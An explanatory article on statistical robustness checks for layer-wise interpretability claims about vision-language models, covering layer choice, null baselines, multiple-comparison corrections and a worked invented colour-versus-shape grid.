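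The best layers for an intervention can come after the layer where attention shifts most. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the largest shift is consistently at layer 11. To reduce hallucinations, the researchers read the saliency map from that layer but strengthened attention in layers 12–22. Several narrower ranges also worked well, but widening the range to layers 10–24 or beyond lowered performance on a general benchmark.

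### The best vision-encoder layer for a task

Most LLaVA-style models pass features from a single late layer of the vision encoder to the language model. Liu and colleagues tested this default by feeding features from other layers through the same trained projector and language model. At least one other layer did better than the default in 13 of 14 model-task combinations.

| Task | LLaVA-Video: gain over layer 26 | Best layer | Video-LLaVA: gain over layer 23 | Best layer |
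|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 1.3 | 27 | 0.0 | 23 |
| POPE, adversarial | 0.4 | 27 | 0.7 | 22 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 1.7 | 27 | 3.3 | 20 |
| CV-Bench 3D | 1.2 | 27 | 1.5 | 21 |
| MMStar | 0.9 | 27 | 0.6 | 21 |
| HD-EPIC, actions | 1.5 | 25 | 1.0 | 22 |
| HD-EPIC, gaze | 1.7 | 23 | 0.6 | 21 |

The gains are in percentage points. The count of 13 out of 14 is less impressive than it sounds, because Liu and colleagues chose the best layer using the same test scores they report. If the default and four other layers were equally good, the default would still lose by chance in about 11 of 14 cases. The action recognition test used only 500 examples, so a gain of 1 percentage point there means five more correct answers.

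The consistency across tasks is better evidence. In LLaVA-Video, layer 27 did best on all five image benchmarks, while earlier layers did best on the two video tasks. In Video-LLaVA, the best layers were all between 20 and 23. The default layer may therefore be slightly worse than neighbouring layers for some tasks, though most of the differences are small.

These scores measure how useful each layer's features are to one already trained model. The projector learned to handle features from the default layer, and the researchers didn't retrain it for the others. An early layer could therefore contain everything a task requires and still score badly because the projector can't translate its features. Training a new projector for each layer would show more fairly what the vision encoder provides, but it wouldn't show which layer to use in the existing model.

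To avoid testing every layer in full, Liu and colleagues tried to predict the best ones from the diversity of their image embeddings. They averaged the visual tokens of each of 100 task examples and measured how evenly the resulting vectors spread over different directions. If λ_j is the share of their variation along direction j, N is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions, the score is

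$$\widehat H=\frac{-\sum_j\lambda_j\log\lambda_j}{\log\min(N,d)}$$

A layer's score is 0 if all the variation lies along one direction and approaches 1 if many directions contribute equally. Calculating it requires no labels or generated answers. In LLaVA-Video, the three layers with the highest scores included the best layer for all seven tasks. In Video-LLaVA, the method identified good regions but was less reliable at finding the exact best layer.

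On LLaVA-Video, the much simpler rule of always choosing the last three layers, 25–27, would do almost as well as the diversity score, because those layers include the best one for six of the seven tasks. The diversity score has an advantage only on the gaze task, where layer 23 was best. Models whose best layers are further from the end would therefore be a better test of its value.

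## Designing a robustness check

A layer profile from one extraction method can't show whether its peaks and reversals come from the model or from the method. A robustness check repeats the measurement over a grid of layers and methods, and compares the results with what the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. The steps are:

1. State the claim and the result that would refute it.
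2. List the layers, methods and other settings before seeing any results.
3. Give every method the same data, and match the strength of any interventions.
4. Repeat the measurement with new seeds and new samples of images.
5. Run null baselines.
6. Choose any "best" layer on one part of the data and test it on another.
7. Correct for the number of settings searched.
8. Report every setting, and limit the conclusion to those where it held.

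Suppose a study claims that colour is easier to recover than shape in a VLM's language model. In this invented example, the language model has 32 layers, and each image shows one object in one of six colours and one of six shapes.

### What would refute the claim

The researcher needs to define "easier to recover", for example as higher test accuracy for colour than for shape, using the visual tokens and the same labelled images for both. Chance accuracy is one in six for colour and for shape, so the two accuracies can be compared directly. If there were six colours but only three shapes, the accuracies would first have to be rescaled to a common chance level, as Theodoridis and colleagues did for their driving scenes.

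The researcher also needs a rule for accepting the claim. Under Mahale's rule with a tolerance of 20%, colour would have to come out ahead in at least 80% of the settings. That still allows shape to be far ahead in a few settings. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) introduces DECIDE, which measures how much each analytic decision and its interactions influence a result, and includes a synthetic case in which some decisions are harmless on average but cause severe problems in rare combinations. To guard against large reversals, the researcher can also require that shape never be ahead by more than, say, 3 percentage points.

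Both conditions should be written down before the main run. Mahale set all thresholds in advance and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Each result was then turned into a conclusion by fixed code rather than a language model, so variation in a judge couldn't add to the disagreement.

Preregistering an analysis isn't enough to show that a finding is robust. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that a preregistered analysis still tests only one combination of the possible choices. A researcher who registers a plan to use a linear probe on layer 12 can't switch layers later, but also doesn't learn what layer 20 would have shown.

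### Which settings belong in the grid

A multiverse analysis should cover all reasonable settings, which *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019) describes as those with firm theoretical or statistical support. Mahale uses a more mechanical criterion, that an option must come from a published implementation. The 2019 paper also cites a study in which 29 teams used the same dataset to answer the same question and reached considerably different conclusions.

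A grid of layers and extraction methods can be too wide as well as too narrow. LogitLens works badly on visual tokens in early layers, so including it there could wrongly count against a claim about what those tokens contain. The researcher can leave it out, but has to give the reason before seeing the results.

A robustness check needs to include retraining the model only if the claim is about what VLMs of that kind generally learn, rather than about one released VLM. *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (2024) shows that the learned representations of one type of autoencoder vary widely with the learning rate and another training setting.

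Comparing layers across models of different sizes requires a common scale, usually normalised depth, which is the layer number ℓ divided by the number of layers L in the same stack. Layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 of 32 are at depths of 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. In a model with 28 layers, these depths correspond to layers 3.5, 10.5, 17.5 and 24.5, so the plan also needs a rounding rule.

Layers at the same normalised depth in two models don't necessarily play the same role. Qwen3-VL adds image features at the first three layers of its language model, whatever the model's size. At a depth of 10%, the nearest layer is layer 3 in the 28-layer version and layer 4 in the 36-layer version, so the features are added at the first of these but not the second. For such models, it makes sense to report both the layer number and the normalised depth.

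### The same data for every method

Savietto and colleagues trained probes and computed class means on different images, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the algorithm. A robustness check should therefore use the same labelled images, token positions and pooling rule for every method. An SAE also needs a large set of unlabelled activations, but researchers should choose its dictionary entry for "red" using only the labelled training images that the other methods get.

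Testing on the same images also makes comparisons more precise. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends evaluating two explanations on the same inputs and analysing the difference for each input. If both scores have variance σ² and a correlation of r, the variance of that difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_1-Y_2)=2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

With a correlation of 0.75, a paired comparison needs only a quarter as many images as one with two separate samples.

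Retraining an SAE with a new seed shows how much it depends on its random initialization, but testing whether the result extends beyond the sample requires new images. Five seeds run on the same 100 images can give identical results that still reflect peculiarities of those images.

### Matching the strength of interventions

Testing a claim about steering also requires choosing one of several ways to match the strength of two interventions. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that this choice can change the result of the comparison. They edited activations in text-only models to make them continue a sentence with "are" instead of "is", or the reverse. Each edit was a weighted sum of the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) entries, with weights from either the SAE's encoder or a separate optimisation.

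They then multiplied the optimised edit by a factor α to match the encoder's edit v_E. One option is to give both edits the same length:

$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert v_E\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The other option is to choose α so that both edits change the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues measured this change as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities before and after the edit.

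On 304 new inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, the two edits' effects on the choice between "is" and "are" differed by an average of 0.181 logits at equal length and 0.021 at equal KL divergence. The encoder's edit switched the answer for 175 inputs. At equal length, the optimised edit failed to switch 11 of these and switched one input that the encoder's edit had not. At equal KL divergence, both edits produced the same answer on every input.

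Matching the length separately at each token position can work better than matching KL divergence. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", the average difference was 0.012 with matched length and 0.047 with matched KL divergence. Matching KL divergence also uses the model's output on the input being tested, which builds in some agreement, so they treat it as a diagnostic.

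Activations often get longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length may be a large change at layer 4 and a small one at layer 28. Scaling the vector in proportion to the average activation length at each layer corrects for this. Matching KL divergence across layers would instead make the total effect on the output equal at every layer. The researcher could then test which layer's effect is most specific to colour, but not which layer's effect is largest.

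### Null baselines

A null baseline removes some part of what could produce a result and leaves the rest of the procedure intact. Different baselines remove different things:

| Null baseline | What it removes | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between images and labels | The method is fitting noise |
| Random directions | The way the method chose its vector | Almost any vector would do |
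| Randomly initialised model | Everything the model learned | The images and the architecture are enough |
| Some layers reinitialised | What those layers learned | The information was already in their input |
| Randomly rotated activations | The link to particular neurons and to the vocabulary | The result doesn't depend on that link |
| Gaussian activations with the same covariance | All structure beyond the covariance | The covariance is enough |

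Some baselines are uninformative for some methods. Suppose a rotation R turns every activation h into Rh. An ordinary linear probe retrained on the rotated activations has the same accuracy as before, because its weights w can be rotated too, and (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. The same rotation would make a lens's output useless, because the vocabulary vectors are not rotated.

A random direction drawn uniformly usually captures less of the variation in the activations than a concept vector does, so it is a weak baseline. Drawing random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations gives a fairer comparison.

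*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for turning any of these baselines into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that appeared to predict the emotions shown. If T is the score and the researcher runs the null baseline B times, the p-value is

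$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Twenty null runs are enough to reach significance at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper applied this test to BERT, a text-only model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than random guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison with random copies therefore measures what training added.

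The equivalent check for a VLM tests what the language model adds to the visual tokens it receives. A researcher could keep the trained vision encoder and projector and reinitialise only the language model's layers. The residual stream would still carry much of the colour and shape information to later layers. If colour led shape by 8 points at layer 12 in both the trained and the reinitialised model, the lead would be real, but the language model's training wouldn't explain it.

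*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained SAEs on text-only models with baseline SAEs that had some parts fixed at or kept close to their random starting values. In one baseline the concept vectors were frozen, in another the encoder was frozen, and in a third each concept vector could move only while its cosine similarity to its random start stayed at 0.8 or higher. The baselines scored about as well as the fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting labelled concepts with a few entries (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72).

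The near-ties show that good scores on these tests can't establish that training found the right directions. They don't prove that trained SAE entries are meaningless, because each baseline leaves some parts trainable and can still learn. For example, a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start. Other tests are more sensitive, such as Li's comparison of the effects of removing matched entries, which no pair involving random concept vectors passed.

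A researcher should also check that the procedure can succeed when there is something to find. Li made two copies of each SAE, one with its entries reordered and rescaled so that it still did the same thing, and one with its encoder's rows shuffled. All 640 pairs from the first set of copies passed, as they should, and none of the 640 from the second did. Without the first check, a negative result could mean that the procedure doesn't work.

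### Searching many layers

The dead salmon seemed to respond because the analysis tested a great many brain locations without correcting for their number. Layer profiles have the same problem. If a concept is absent from all 32 layers and each layer gets an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-0.95^{32}\approx0.81$$

With three extraction methods there are 96 tests, and the chance rises to 99%.

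The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. When the tests are correlated, it remains valid but can be much too strict. Neighbouring layers in a residual stream have similar activations, so testing 32 layers gives fewer than 32 independent chances of a false positive. The researcher also needs at least 639 null runs to get a p-value as low as 0.0016 at a single layer.

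A permutation test on the maximum takes the correlation into account. Gröger and colleagues used the same idea to calibrate the best alignment score among many pairs of layers. For the colour and shape example it works as follows:

1. For every test image and every setting, subtract 1 for a correct shape from 1 for a correct colour, with 0 for errors. The average over images is the setting's score.
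2. For each image, flip a coin. On heads, swap its colour and shape results in every setting at once.
3. Recompute the scores of all settings and divide each by its typical random variation.
4. Record the largest absolute value in the whole grid.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and compare the real scores, divided in the same way, with these maxima.

A setting counts as significant if its real score exceeds 95% of the maxima. Using the same swaps for every layer and method preserves the correlations among them. The test would be no stricter than a single-layer test if all layers were identical, and about as strict as Bonferroni if they were independent. Dividing each score by its setting's random variation keeps one noisy layer from setting the threshold for all the others, a problem that was part of Shi and colleagues' objection to the alignment calibration.

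The shuffle has to match the claim being tested. Shuffling the colour labels would test whether colour is recoverable at all, whereas swapping colour and shape results tests whether one is easier to recover than the other. Swapping results doesn't retrain the probes or SAEs, so the researcher has to repeat the training separately to measure variation between runs.

Whether a correction for multiple comparisons is necessary also depends on the claim. "Colour is easier at some layer" needs one, because each layer tested is another chance of a false positive. "Colour is easier at every layer in the grid" needs no correction, provided every layer has to pass its own 5% test. If that claim is false, colour isn't easier in at least one layer, and that layer has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the claim as a whole has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

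Even when the best layer's result is significant, it tends to overestimate the size of the effect. Suppose the true accuracy is 70% at all 32 layers, and the researcher tests each on a separate set of 100 images. The best layer will score about 79% on average, but its expected accuracy on new images is still 70%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends reporting the uncorrected estimate along with a corrected interval, so that readers can see how selection affects confidence.

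The cleanest solution is to choose the layer on one set of images and measure the effect on another. Li used three separate sets of 500 images, one to predict which removals would have matching effects, one for the first scores and one for a repeat. The study also marks every analysis that Li added after seeing the first results. Qi and colleagues rechecked their chosen layer on a second dataset, which served a similar purpose.

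### The invented grid

Suppose the researcher measures colour accuracy minus shape accuracy with three methods at four layers. The invented differences, in percentage points, are:

| Method | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | +2 | +3 | +1 | +2 | +2.0 |
| Class mean | +12 | +9 | −4 | −6 | +2.8 |
| SAE | +10 | +8 | −5 | −7 | +1.5 |
| Mean | +8.0 | +6.7 | −2.7 | −3.7 | +2.1 |

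The claim fails both conditions. Colour is ahead in eight of the 12 settings, or 67%, which is less than the required 80%, and shape is ahead by more than 3 points in the other four. The overall mean of +2.1 and the mean for each method seem to support the claim, but with class means and the SAE, the sign reverses between layers 12 and 20.

A variance decomposition shows how much of the variation comes from each choice. It writes the difference at layer l with method m as

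$$d_{lm}=\mu+\alpha_l+\beta_m+\gamma_{lm}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, α is how far a layer's mean lies from it, and β is the same for a method. The interaction γ is whatever remains. For the probe at layer 4, the layer mean is 8.0 and the method mean is 2.0, so the interaction is 2 − 8.0 − 2.0 + 2.1 = −5.9. Squaring and adding up the terms over all 12 settings gives:

| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
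|---|---|---|
| Layer | 334.9 | 69.6% |
| Method | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Interaction | 142.8 | 29.7% |
| Total | 480.9 | 100% |

The 0.7% understates how much the method matters, because the differences between the three methods cancel out when averaged over layers. At layer 4, the class-mean result is 10 points above the probe's, and at layer 28 it is 8 points below. The interaction between layer and method includes this effect.

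The shares also depend on which layers are in the grid. If the grid had only layers 4 and 12, the method would account for 91% of the variation and the layer for 3%. The percentages therefore don't carry over to a study that uses other layers.

With one value per setting, the interaction also includes random noise. Three methods and four layers give (3 − 1)(4 − 1) = 6 independent interaction terms, so noise adds an average of 6σ² to the interaction's sum of squares, where σ is the standard deviation of a setting's result across repeated runs. That is 6 of the 142.8 if σ = 1, but 150 if σ = 5, in which case noise could explain the entire interaction. Repeated runs are therefore needed to estimate σ.

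It's worth analysing the conclusion as well as the score. Mahale's flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen settings lead to different conclusions. If n_c of N settings lead to conclusion c,

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here eight settings favour colour and four favour shape, so the share of pairs that disagree is F = 1 − (56 + 12)/132, or 48%. The share is 33% for pairs at the same layer and 44% for pairs with the same method, so agreeing on a single method would reduce disagreement only slightly.

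Scores and conclusions can depend on different choices. In Mahale's study, the evaluation metric explained only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size, but it influenced the conclusion more than any other choice. Holding the metric constant lowered the flip rate only from 73% to 59%.

The invented grid would support a conclusion such as "At layers 4 and 12, colour was easier to recover than shape with all three methods, by 2 to 12 percentage points. At layers 20 and 28, colour was still easier to recover with the probe, by 1 or 2 points, but shape was easier with class means and the SAE, by 4 to 7." This conclusion doesn't cover layers 13–19, which the researcher didn't measure. The researcher also split the layers into earlier and later groups after seeing the results, so the split needs to be confirmed on new images.

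### When methods disagree

Both methods could be right even though they disagree at layers 20 and 28. Colour might still be linearly decodable at these later layers but mixed with more variation from other sources, which a trained probe, unlike a class-mean vector, can cancel. The probe would then detect the colour information even though it no longer stands out along the line between the class averages.

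The researcher can test this explanation by multiplying the class-mean vectors by the inverse covariance of the activations, which makes them approximate ideal probes. If the class-mean results at layers 20 and 28 then move from −4 and −6 to around +2, the covariance explains the disagreement. If they don't move, some other difference between the methods is responsible.

The original wording of the claim determines which result counts. If the claim was about what a linear readout can recover, the probe is the relevant method and the other two measure something else. The researcher has to decide which method is relevant before seeing the results, because afterward it's always possible to interpret the claim in a way that favors the preferred method.

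Sometimes several explanations fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. One analysis could find that A alone reproduces the output and another that B alone does, and both would be correct. Setting either component to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that the network uses both. In a VLM, copies of "red" in the visual tokens and in a later text token could produce the same kind of disagreement. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of picking one.

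### When agreement misleads

All three methods favour colour over shape at layers 4 and 12, but they could share a bias. Suppose they all average the visual tokens. Every patch of a red square can contribute "red" to the average, but recognising the square depends on how its edges are arranged, which averaging largely discards. The methods would then agree because they share a pooling rule. Adding a second pooling rule to the grid would test this.

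The images could also favour colour, because six strongly different colours may be easier to tell apart than a hexagon and an octagon. No extraction method can correct for that. Repeating the check with more similar colours would show how far the result depends on the images, and testing the randomly initialised model would show how much of colour's lead exists without training. In any case, the claim should name the colours and shapes used.

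Methods whose results always move together also shouldn't count as independent evidence. In the invented grid, class means and the SAE never differ by more than 2 points, so they may be measuring almost the same thing. Reporting that "two of three methods favour shape at later layers" would therefore overstate the evidence.

Data with a known answer can expose a bias that all methods share. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known vectors, some active far more often than others. Four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the vectors and the fourth recovered 43%. All four mostly found the frequently active ones. If all four failed to find a rare concept in a real model, their agreement would be poor evidence that the model lacks it. The Elements dataset of Nicolson and colleagues allows a similar check for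 images, since the concepts that define each class are known.

### When the full grid costs too much

The compute needed for a grid depends mostly on the extraction method. One pass through the model yields the activations of every layer, and probes and class means take little further computation. Each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' study, however, took about 12 hours on one graphics card. At that rate, five seeds at each of 32 layers would take 80 days on one card. A sensible compromise is to run probes and class means at every layer and train SAEs at a few layers chosen in advance.

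Saving runs by changing one choice at a time can be badly misleading, because this design can't detect interactions between layer and method. Suppose the researcher in the invented example starts with the probe at layer 4, tries it at the other three layers, and then tries the other two methods at layer 4. All six results are positive, so the claim looks robust. But four of the six untested settings give negative results, because the effect of changing the method depends on the layer.

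Drawing settings at random from the declared grid is safer. If at least 20% of a large grid disagreed with the claim, the chance that 14 randomly chosen settings would all agree with it would be below 5%, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. Fourteen agreeing settings therefore support the claim with a tolerance of 20% disagreement. A tolerance of 10% requires 29 settings, and 5% requires 59. These numbers hold however large the grid is, but a random sample can easily miss a rare combination with a severe effect.

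*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* offers a more efficient approach. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results from the settings already tested and predicts the results of the others, along with their uncertainty. It then uses these predictions to choose which settings to test next, with the aim of exploring the grid rather than finding the best result. For layer profiles, this would work best if neighbouring layers behave similarly, because a sudden reversal between two tested layers could go unnoticed.

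Null baselines often need less computation than one might expect. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several require a single pass through the model or less, and researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. The swapping test requires no retraining because the swaps affect only the recorded results.

### Reporting the result

A report on a robustness check should give the value and uncertainty for every setting, not just the mean or the result for the best layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable single estimates in circuit discovery can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. For the invented grid, a table of 12 intervals would take little more space than the sentence "colour is easier by 2.1 points on average".

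Failed settings also belong in the report. In Mahale's study, 52% of the planned settings produced no usable circuit, with failure rates ranging from 0.3% under one evaluation metric to 78% under another. As a result, a metric used in a quarter of the planned settings produced over half of the results. The same could happen with SAEs if a dictionary has no entry for "triangle" at some layers. Omitting those layers without saying so would make shape look easier to recover than it is.

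Averages across settings need to be broken down by size when the settings produce objects of different sizes. Across all of Mahale's settings, conclusions from the discovered circuits varied more than those from random circuits, but at equal size they varied less. In a study of VLMs, the length of a steering vector or the number of active SAE entries could affect averages in a similar way, since both can change with depth.

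The remaining items are the reasons for including or excluding each setting, the null baselines and what each removes, the number of layers and methods searched, and any changes to the plan. Mahale kept a dated record of such changes and noted whether each came before or after the affected result. With that record, readers can distinguish a reversal the researcher predicted from one first noticed in the data.
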